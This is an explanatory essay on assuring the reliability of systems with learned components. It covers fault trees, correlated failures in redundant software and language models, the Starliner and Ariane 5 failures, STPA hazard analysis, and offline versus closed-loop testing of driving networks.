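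Dong and colleagues begin with a hazard analysis. Engineers check each data flow in the robot against a list of guide words, such as "too late" and "wrong value", and ask what each deviation could cause. For example, if the object detector mistakes one thing for another, it passes a wrong value to the path planner, and the robot may come too close to a pipeline. The engineers link such events into chains and combine the chains in a fault tree, a diagram that shows how component failures lead to a hazard. An OR gate in the tree means that any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means that all the causes must occur together. Given a probability for each component failure, the engineers can calculate the probability of the hazard. Alternatively, they can fix a tolerable probability for the hazard and look for component probabilities that achieve it. Since many combinations may work, Dong and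 colleagues recommend trying several and checking which components matter most. They suggest basing the tolerable probability on the record of human divers and remote operators, but warn that there may be too little data.

Whether a component is good enough can depend on what share of errors another component catches. Suppose the hospital using the referral assistant accepts wrong urgencies on at most 1% of letters. If the checker catches 90% of errors, the reader, the retriever and the language model may together be wrong on 10% of letters, and their combined error rate of 5.9% meets that target. If the checker catches 60%, they may be wrong on only 2.5%, or roughly 0.8% each if they share the allowance equally, and all three exceed that limit.

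Dong and colleagues state the classifier's target as a probability of misclassification per random input, where "random" means drawn from the operational profile. They divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. The misclassification rate is then

$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i,$$

where $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the chance that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell. They estimate $\mathrm{Op}_i$ by smoothing a sample of operational data and $\lambda_i$ by running the classifier on many points in the cell. In a demonstration, the inputs are points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. If all cells count equally, the misclassification rate is 0.30%, but with the operational profile as weights it is 0.49%. The mistakes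 cluster near the border between the two classes, in the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common.

The same classifier mislabelled 1.8% of the points in an ordinary test. The gap needs explaining, because the method assumes that the data follow the operational profile, and if they do, the ordinary test error already estimates $\lambda$. In another demonstration the gap is wider, with a test error of 8.0% and a weighted rate of 0.83%. Dong and colleagues take the low rates as a sign that the classifier is robust to small changes in its inputs. Another possible reason is that many cells contain no labelled data, and in those cells the method accepts the classifier's majority answer as correct. A region where the classifier is consistently wrong would then look almost faultless. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if such regions exist. An assessor should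 probably not replace a test error with a lower calculated rate until somebody has explained the difference.

Photographs have far too many possible cells, so for the robot they compress each image to eight numbers, estimate the profile from those, and evaluate only a sample of cells. They also warn that developers often collect equal amounts of training data for each kind of object, so the data doesn't show how often the robot will meet each kind. Their calculation covers only the labels the detector assigns. The detector's errors in locating and tracking objects, or in detecting them on time, need separate figures.

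### Redundant channels

Designers can also put in two components, or channels, that do the same job, so that the system fails only if both do. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 1,000,000. Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both. The probability that both fail is

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

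With $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 demands. Assuming independence hardly affected the hospital's series calculation, but here it changes the answer a hundredfold. Shared failures account for nearly all the total, so adding a third channel with the same weakness would barely lower it.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, points out that redundant components may share software, communications, calibration or power. Engineers can find many of these shared dependencies by inspecting the design, but it is harder to know whether two separately written programs contain the same mistake. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* compares redundant software with redundant hardware, which works well because physical wear generally causes independent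 failures. Design faults don't come from wear, so the success of redundant hardware is weak evidence that redundant software will do as well.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system compares the results. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. The usual reliability calculation for such systems assumed that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

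Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

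The versions were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict fewer than 130 if they failed independently. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

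About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and versions from both universities shared them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Several programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot the case in which the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail. The version written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

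Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$, which is a measure of how difficult that input is. If two teams really do work independently, both of their versions fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over the operational profile, the probability that both fail is

$$E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

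The first term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose each version fails on 10% of the hardest 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 uses, and both fail together once in 10,000. That is the same rate as when 10% of failures are shared, even though the two teams share no parts and never communicate.

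In Knight and Leveson's tables, the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, so independence would predict about 0.5 joint failures for a randomly chosen pair. Their counts of multiple failures give an estimated average of about 13, which is 26 times as many. If the system can do something safe when the two versions disagree, like the red signals in Gothenburg, a single version still fails about 54 times as often as a pair.

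The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson stress that the result may not extend to other programs. They also say it does not show that N-version programming is useless. They suggest that software developers should look for common weaknesses and change their designs to remove them, as hardware designers do, instead of hoping that separate development will produce different mistakes. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence in extremely reliable systems, because failures of one channel are already rare and joint failures would be far rarer.

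### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers can now get a second channel by using a language model from another company instead of hiring a second team. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong options would have given 13%. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time, where random choice would have given 33%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often than others. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

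Some agreement on wrong answers is expected because writers of multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation also covers this case, because a tempting option makes a question hard for every model. Agreement on wrong answers also makes voting less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%, but that answer often lost the vote.

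Models also make correlated errors in numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of different small models correlate at about 0.6 when they estimate rough quantities. Averaging 30 estimates typically gave only about 2% of the improvement expected from unbiased, independent estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation between forecasters is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

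Correlations between pairs of channels do not determine how often a whole group fails at once. Suppose two coins are flipped, and channel A fails if the first lands heads and channel B fails if the second does. If a third channel, C, fails whenever the coins match, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If C instead fails whenever the coins differ, all three never fail together. In both cases each channel fails half the time and every pair is independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a general version of this point and argues that developers should measure the joint failure rate directly. If all the models are wrong on a share $\beta$ of questions (not the $\beta$ used above), no system that selects one of their answers can be right on more than a share $1-\beta$.

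Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 95% interval around the measured rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading would also make all the models look wrong on the same problem, and Chen had already replaced one grading program that misjudged wordy answers.

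Mixing different models sometimes reduces shared errors. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), AI observers had to interpret other players' moves in the card game Hanabi. When a player had received a hint, copies of one Claude model all misread that player 9.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for a mix of four Claude models that were individually less accurate. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, correlated at only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while those of eight weaker models correlated at 0.90 on average. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' finding that better models share more mistakes, so developers will have to measure correlation on their own task. When language models judged which of two answers was better in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models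 from different companies, but at only 0.07 between a frontier model and an openly available one.

These last two figures can show what shared errors would do to the hospital's checker, if they applied to referral letters. Suppose the checker is a second language model that assigns its own urgency and sends every disagreement to the nurse. Let the first model be wrong on a share $p$ of letters and the checker on a share $q$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. Both are wrong on

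$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

of letters. To keep the example simple, assume that they then choose the same wrong urgency, so the error gets through. If both models are wrong on 3% of letters and their errors are independent, the checker catches 97% of the first model's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.07 it catches 90%, and with 0.42 it catches 56%. These are close to the 90% and 60% in the hospital's earlier calculation, although the reason there was different. Developers of frontier AI face the same problem when they put several safeguards in layers.

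A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice. A checker that is wrong on 10% of letters, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the first model's, catches 78% of the first model's mistakes. The more accurate checker, whose errors have a correlation of 0.42 with the first model's, catches 56%. The less accurate checker would take more of the nurse's time, however, because the correctly sorted letters it sends to the nurse would make up 9.3% of all letters, up from 1.7%.

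## Systems that fail although every component works

In the calculations so far, every wrong result comes from a part that did its job badly. But some systems fail even though every part does its job, or because of a small fault that every test of the part missed. Boeing's Starliner test flight in 2019 and the first Ariane 5 launch in 1996 are among the best-documented examples.

### The Starliner test flight

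Boeing built the Starliner capsule to take astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA. On 20 December 2019 it made its first orbital flight, without a crew, on an Atlas V rocket from another company, United Launch Alliance. It was due to dock with the station about 25 hours later and then land in New Mexico. The rocket released the capsule on the intended path, which fell just short of orbit, so the capsule had to fire its own engines 31 minutes after launch.

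The engines did not fire on time. The capsule's software started each step of the mission when a trigger condition came true. The trigger for this step was a time on the mission clock, which should have counted from zero at lift-off. Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues (2020), four NASA flight directors, explain in *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* that the clock had started about 11 hours before launch. The time for the engine firing had already passed on that clock, so the software skipped it. Controllers in Houston sent commands for a manual firing, but radio interference kept interrupting the link, and the capsule began to fire while its solar panels were facing the sun and its engines were facing the wrong way. It reached a safe orbit with too little fuel left to visit the station, and landed on 22 December.

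Starliner got the wrong time from the rocket's computer. Boeing's software should have copied the time during the terminal count, the last phase of the countdown, when the rocket sets its time for lift-off. Instead, it copied the time about 11 hours too early. John Mulholland, who managed the Starliner programme at Boeing, told reporters that the software lacked the condition that it wait for the terminal count, according to SpaceNews.

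After the missed firing, Boeing's engineers searched the rest of the software and, late on 21 December, found an error that would have taken effect near the end of the flight. Before re-entry, the capsule drops its service module, which then fires thrusters to move out of the way. The module's propulsion controller relies on a "jet map", a list of its thrusters and valves, and needs a different map once the module is flying alone. The software contained only the map for the joined spacecraft. The engineers uploaded a correction about three hours before landing. Boeing (2020) said only that the outcome was "unclear", but Paul Hill, a member of NASA's safety panel, said the error could have led to "catastrophic spacecraft failure", as Aviation Week reported in *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software*.

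### Why the tests passed

Boeing had tested the software at length, but in segments, each covering one phase of the mission. According to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, Mulholland explained in February 2020 that a single simulated run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and that the engineers thought it more logical to divide the mission and run many tests of each piece. He denied that anyone had taken shortcuts. *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* (Weitering, 2020) adds that Boeing had considered the segmented tests adequate and comprehensive, while members of NASA's safety panel were surprised to learn that there had been no full end-to-end test.

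Testing a mission in segments has advantages. In the time one full run takes, engineers could repeat a half-hour phase 50 times under different conditions, and they can trace a failure more easily in a short test. But testers who start mid-mission have to supply the starting state themselves, and if they set the clock correctly, the test will miss any clock error that an earlier phase would have passed on. Boeing and United Launch Alliance simulated the launch together, but they stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket, before anything depended on the clock. Mulholland said that running the simulation "a number of minutes longer" would have uncovered the problem.

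So catching the clock error did not require all 25 hours. The full run to docking would have missed the jet map error, because it would have ended before the capsule dropped its service module. Even a run to landing could have missed it. In the qualification test for that phase, Boeing replaced the propulsion controller with an emulator, a program that imitates hardware, because the real controller was in New Mexico for thruster test firings. The emulator did not have the correct jet map, so the test missed the error. By the time of the flight, the real controller was back in the laboratory, and the engineers found the mistake by repeating the sequence with it.

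Component tests could have caught both errors. Testers could have given the clock software a time from before the terminal count and checked that the software rejected it. They would have had to think of using such an early time, because a test with a time from the last minutes of the countdown would pass with or without the condition. For the jet map, they could have set up the real controller as if the service module were flying alone and checked which thrusters each command fired. The radio trouble would have been harder to find. Of the 37 interruptions, 36 occurred over northern Europe and Russia, so a laboratory test of the receiver would have had to reproduce radio signals that the engineers had not anticipated.

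A joint review team from NASA and Boeing found 49 gaps in the software testing, according to GeekWire. The team made 80 recommendations, broken down in Burghardt's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020): 35 on processes and operations, 21 on testing and simulation, 10 on requirements, 7 on software, and 7 on hardware changes and retaining knowledge. For example, Boeing was to run an end-to-end test before each flight with as much real flight hardware as possible, and to check that its tests covered every requirement with several logical conditions (NASA release, reproduced in *CST-100 Update*, 2020). The second recommendation seems to address errors like the missing terminal count condition. Kathy Lueders, then head of human spaceflight at NASA, described the trouble as "across interfaces", SpaceNews reported.

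According to SciTechDaily, in April 2021 the Starliner mission teams rehearsed the next flight from 26 hours before launch through docking to landing. The rehearsal covered the hour at which the clock had gone wrong, but it could not show how real thrusters would behave in space. On the first flight with astronauts, in 2024, Starliner lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the station, and NASA later listed hardware failures and "qualification gaps" among the causes.

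### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5 is a closer example than Starliner of a system that failed although every component worked, because Starliner's software lacked a condition that Boeing had intended. The first Ariane 5 broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its launch sequence, after its two guidance units had shut down exactly as their specification required. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), by the chair of the inquiry board, describes the chain of events.

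The units measured the rocket's movements and sent the measurements to a main computer, which steered the engine nozzles. Engineers had taken the design, and nearly all the software, from Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that controllers could restart an interrupted countdown without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay alike. As a result, the alignment software ran for about 40 seconds of flight, calculating results that served no purpose.

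One result depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software had to convert this result from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four, reasoning that the others were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the velocity variable on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. As a hypothetical example, suppose the value peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 and grows in proportion to velocity. The limit would be more than three times that peak, but on Ariane 5 the value would reach 50,000 and exceed it.

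The overflow raised an error. The specification required a unit to report any error and stop its processor. Stopping makes sense after a random hardware fault, because a backup can take over. But the backup unit ran the same software on the same flight and had stopped about a twentieth of a second earlier, for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and air forces tore the boosters from the rocket.

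The supplier had tested the guidance unit under harsher conditions than anyone expected on Ariane 5. Nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. Lions and the board concluded that a ground test of the unit on a turntable, with simulated acceleration signals, would have exposed the failure.

There was another opportunity in the closed-loop tests, in which a component's outputs change the inputs it receives next. Engineers simulated many complete flights in which the main computer steered a simulated rocket and then received new measurements of its movement. They had planned to include the real guidance units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead, for four reasons:

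- The units should already count as fully qualified from their own tests.
- The test electronics could not produce signals as precise as the navigation software needed.
- Only a model could imitate the ways in which a unit might fail.
- The units worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulation in steps of six, which made them difficult to connect.

The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but objected that a system test also has to verify the whole system for its particular use, and that it would have been worth accepting less precise signals to do this. The tests could have revealed the failure if they had included the real units. The first reason on the list, that the unit could be left out of the system test because it had passed its own tests, is a decomposition argument with no sideclaim.

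### Four mechanisms

These accidents involve four mechanisms, which can occur together but call for different checks.

**Mismatched assumptions.** One component can misinterpret what another supplies. Starliner's software used a value from the rocket's computer as the lift-off time before the terminal count, when it was not yet one. Ariane's main computer treated the diagnostic data as flight data. Engineers can find such mismatches by reading the documentation if it records what each component supplies and what the other expects. After the Starliner flight, NASA reviewed the interface documents to establish which data source was definitive for each connection.

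A component can do the right thing at the wrong moment. Copying the rocket's time is correct during the terminal count, and aligning a guidance unit is correct before lift-off, but either can be wrong at other times. A test that checks what a component does but not when it does it will miss such errors, as will a test that ends before the consequences appear.

**Changed operating conditions.** In these failures, an unchanged component is used under a different operational profile. Ariane 4's guidance software, reused on Ariane 5, was certain to fail on any flight with a high enough horizontal velocity soon after lift-off. Such flights practically never occurred on Ariane 4, so the fault added almost nothing to the probability of failure on demand. Every normal Ariane 5 flight reached that velocity, so the same fault made failure almost certain, and Ariane 4's long record of success gave no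 warning of it. Starliner's propulsion controller also used a design from another programme.

**Unsafe combinations of correct behaviour.** Stopping a faulty processor and keeping an identical unit as a backup are each reasonable, but together they meant that a single software error would remove all guidance. The board recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best available data. That is a decision about the whole rocket, and a supplier who knows only one unit's specification has no reason to make it.

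### Safety as control of the whole

Leveson concludes from accidents like these that safety is a property of a system, not of its components. One of her examples in *Engineering a Safer World* is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The lander's legs produced brief false signals as they unfolded, which was normal for the sensors. The software was designed to shut down the engines when the sensors registered a landing, and it probably did so while the craft was still in the air. Both the legs and the software worked as specified.

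Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a program, a person or an organisation, gives commands and receives feedback. It also has a representation of the current state of what it controls, which she calls a process model. An accident can happen when that model is wrong, even if the controller works perfectly. Starliner's software, for example, gave the wrong commands because its model had the mission 11 hours further along than it was.

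Her method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps.

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or states of the system, that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each part and what feedback returns.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be hazardous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
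4. They look for scenarios that could produce each unsafe command, such as missing feedback or a wrong process model, and write constraints to prevent them.

Unlike an ordinary fault tree, STPA also covers commands that are unsafe when nothing has broken. For Starliner, analysts would include a missed first engine firing in the third step and look for what could make the clock wrong in the fourth. That is easy to say in hindsight, and they might still not have thought of a time copied too early. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) reports that in comparisons STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more. This is encouraging, but the report comes from the method's own developers, and a longer list of scenarios does not show how many accidents a team would prevent.

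Engineers can use existing methods, such as assume-guarantee contracts and integration tests, to find problems in how components interact. Lions and the board thought that a declared limit on the guidance unit would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. In an assume-guarantee contract, that limit would be an assumption. A slightly longer integration test would have caught Starliner's clock error.

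But contracts and tests cover only the interactions that somebody chooses to examine. Mulholland said his team had not recognised how sensitive the mission was to the clock, and people don't write contracts about things they believe are unimportant. They also can't test every combination. Six components form 15 pairs but 57 groups of two or more, and ten components form 1,013 such groups, without counting differences in timing. Engineers can use STPA to choose which interactions to examine, then turn the resulting constraints into contracts and tests. The approaches can therefore complement each other, though both still depend on the analysts' imagination.

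### A Friday letter at the hospital

In the case of the referral assistant, suppose the booking office's software books a routine appointment if it has no urgency for a letter after 48 hours, so that no patient is forgotten because a letter was lost. To avoid double bookings, it discards any urgency that arrives after a booking. The checker holds back the urgency of a doubtful letter until the nurse has reviewed it. The nurse works Monday to Friday and has to review each letter by the end of the next working day.

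A letter arrives at 4 p.m. on a Friday. The document reader copies it correctly, the record retriever fetches the right history, and the language model correctly rates the letter as urgent. Because the symptoms are unusual, the checker sends the letter to the nurse, as its specification requires. At 4 p.m. on Sunday, the booking software still has no urgency rating, so it books a routine appointment four months away. On Monday morning, well within her time limit, the nurse confirms that the letter is urgent, but the booking software discards her answer.

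Every component met its specification, but without the checker the patient would have had an early appointment. The checker's own test would count this letter as a false alarm that took a minute or two of the nurse's time. The calculation of the assistant's reliability would count it as a success, because the reader, the retriever and the model were all correct.

All four mechanisms contribute. The checker was designed to treat a missing urgency as "under review", while the booking software was designed to treat it as "lost". The 48-hour limit is longer than a night but shorter than a weekend. If the hospital tested the assistant from a Monday to a Friday, the trial ended before the conditions changed, much as Boeing's joint simulation ended before the first engine firing. Each rule is also sensible by itself.

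With STPA, analysts would list the command "book a routine appointment" and ask when it would be hazardous, such as while an urgent letter is waiting for the nurse. They would then notice that the booking software receives no feedback about letters under review, and could require the checker to send it. Comparing contracts would also work if someone had recorded the assumption that any letter without an urgency after 48 hours is lost. But the programmer who wrote the rule may have thought of it as a harmless default and not realized that it relied on an assumption.

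### A routing error at Anthropic

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes another fault between components, which affected users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Anthropic had set up some servers for a coming version of its service that would accept inputs of up to a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent some short requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to those servers, and users got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to the model. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so errors clustered on particular users.

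This case resembles Starliner more than the hospital's Friday letter because the routing code contained a mistake. But a test of the model on the correct servers would have shown nothing wrong, and the load-balancing change caused harm only in combination with the earlier error. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company corrected the routing and said it would also run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

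## Testing a learned component alone and inside its system

When a learned component acts on its surroundings, its mistakes can lead it to inputs that its test never contained. Researchers in automated driving have measured how much this matters by testing the same neural networks both alone and in control of a vehicle.

The simplest such network receives an image from a camera behind the windscreen and returns a steering angle. In an offline test, also called an open-loop test, testers show it recorded images and compare its angles with those that a good driver chose. A common score is the mean absolute error,

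$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\theta_i - \hat\theta_i|,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the driver's angle for image $i$ and $\hat\theta_i$ is the network's. Whatever the network answers, the next image stays the same. In a closed-loop test the network steers a car, usually a simulated one, so each answer moves the car and changes the next image. Testers then record what the car does, such as leaving its lane.

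An assurance case that relies on the offline test needs a sideclaim such as "If the average steering error on recorded images is small enough, the car will stay in its lane."

### How steering errors accumulate or cancel

Suppose a car makes ten steering errors a second, each shifting it sideways by 2 cm. If the errors alternate between left and right, the car never strays more than 2 cm. If they all go left, it is a metre off course after five seconds, even though the mean absolute error is the same.

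This leaves out the network's reaction to its own drift. A car that has moved left sees the road from a new position, and the network may steer it back. Let $x_t$ be the car's distance from the centre of the lane at step $t$, $b$ the steady drift per step and $k$ the share of the distance that the network corrects at each step. Then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + b.$$

With a drift of $b = 2$ cm and $k = 0.1$, the car settles $b/k$, or 20 cm, from the centre, which is harmless. With $k = 0.01$, the settling point is 2 metres from the centre, so the car leaves the lane. A good driver stays near the centre, so nearly all the recorded images show the road from there, and testers can use them to estimate $b$ but not $k$.

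Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found evidence that this missing information matters. They trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA driving simulator and tested each on 25 trips. They then compared offline error with the share of trips completed in a town and weather not used in training, using only the half of the networks that scored better offline. With recorded images from a single forward camera, the correlation (ignoring its sign) between squared steering error and success was only 0.39. It rose to 0.54 when they disturbed the driver's steering so that the recording included recoveries. With images from two additional cameras, angled 30 degrees to the left and right, it reached 0.77.

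Changing the score also raised the correlation with success, from 0.61 for absolute error to 0.65 for a score based only on whether the network chose left, right or straight on. Surprisingly, adding up errors over successive moments did not help, perhaps because the errors were still measured along the expert's path instead of the network's.

Besides accumulated errors, brief but serious mistakes can also make an average misleading. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar offline errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one. The second network could drive straight for a while but turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake of that kind hardly changes an average over thousands of images.

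### What offline tests missed

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) examined whether a steering network that passes offline tests also keeps the car in its lane. They tested two publicly available networks from a Udacity competition, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 scenarios each in the commercial driving simulator PreScan. The offline and closed-loop verdicts disagreed in 44% of the scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

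Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) reported the larger study in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* They added a third network, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of values of 32 settings, such as weather and road shape. A network passed offline if its mean absolute error was below 2.5 degrees. They calculated that an error of 2.5 degrees would take a car about a metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. A network passed the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre, and otherwise they counted a safety violation. The two tests gave different verdicts in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda.

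| Network | Violations in 90 closed-loop tests | Violations the offline test missed | Scenarios with large offline errors | Large errors that came with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 15 | 15 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 24 | 23 |

Across the three networks, the offline test missed 150 of 224 violations. But of the 76 cases with large offline errors, 74 also had a violation. The two exceptions were close to both thresholds, and Ul Haq and colleagues attributed them to short roads that ended before the car had drifted far enough.

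These counts also show that an offline pass was weak evidence that the car would drive without a violation. The cars committed a violation in 83% of all scenarios, and in 77% of those that the network had passed offline. The networks drove poorly in these scenarios, many of which had rain, snow or fog, while the recorded test images showed only sunny weather. With networks that drove better, the percentages would be different, and a pass might be stronger or weaker evidence.

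Since one simulation could take up to 20 or 30 minutes, Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the offline test would be enough. They used over 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation to find rules that predict from a scenario's settings whether the offline and simulation results will agree. No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The most accurate rule overall predicted disagreement, which occurred in about 95% of Autumn's scenarios on curved roads. The rules also differed between networks, so testers could not apply them to a new one. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that offline results cannot reduce the amount of closed-loop testing. That seems right for accepting a network, but their figures suggest that a bad offline result could often be enough to reject one without simulation.

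### A replication that disagrees

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* and got a different answer. They objected that an average over a whole drive dilutes the errors made just before the car leaves the road. They also objected that the correct angles came from an autopilot that had taken a different path and so had seen different images.

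They trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur to drive a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track, and to drive a simulated copy of the car and track. They caused failures by corrupting the camera images, for example with artificial fog. They scored only the three seconds before the car left the track, and used the steering angle from the most similar training image as the correct angle for each image. In simulation, the offline and closed-loop results now agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. With the physical car, they agreed in 83% and 86%. When they went back to averaging over whole drives, the offline test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 simulated failures and 9 of Chauffeur's 18.

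The scoring therefore matters a great deal, but testers can choose those three seconds only after the car has failed. The comparison was also easy because all the failed drives had corrupted images and all the successful ones had clean images, so the offline test never had to recognise a drive that succeeded despite corrupted images. The replication shows that the networks' errors are visible just before a failure, which should help engineers find the cause, but it does not show that testers could have predicted the failure without letting the car drive. Engineers have to make an assurance case in advance, so the comparison by Ul Haq and colleagues is closer to their situation.

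The results from the physical car do weaken the other finding, that large offline errors nearly always mean unsafe driving. In 9 of its 36 successful cases, the car drove safely even though the offline error was above the threshold. On one straight stretch, for example, the human driver had to correct the car's course after taking a bend fast, while the network steered almost straight ahead, which also worked well.

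Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that offline tests are enough for a network that only warns the driver, because its outputs don't control the car. The language model in the referral assistant is similar, since the urgency it assigns to one letter rarely affects the text of the next. The similarity is weaker if the model can ask the retriever for older records, because a poor request then determines what it reads next.

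### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

Many automated cars have a separate detector, which reports the positions of surrounding objects to a planner, which chooses a path. The usual offline score for a detector is average precision, which combines how many real objects it finds with how many false ones it reports. In its basic form, this score penalises a missed pedestrian behind the car as heavily as one 15 metres ahead. Planner-centric metrics try to correct this. Testers run the planner twice on the same recorded moment, once with the true objects $s$ and once with the detector's report $\hat s$, and measure how far apart the two plans are:

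$$\text{cost of the error} = d\big(\pi(s),\, \pi(\hat s)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the planner and $d$ is a measure of distance between plans. If the car is moving forward, missing the pedestrian behind it will probably leave the plan unchanged, making the distance zero. Missing the pedestrian ahead changes the plan from braking to continuing.

This includes some of the system in the component's test but leaves out other parts. The score depends on the planner, so a detector that suits one planner may not suit the next one, and errors on objects that the planner wrongly ignores don't affect the score. A large change in the plan can also be harmless, such as passing a parked van a little earlier. Each comparison covers one recorded moment, so it doesn't show where the car would be ten seconds after a changed plan or how other drivers would respond.

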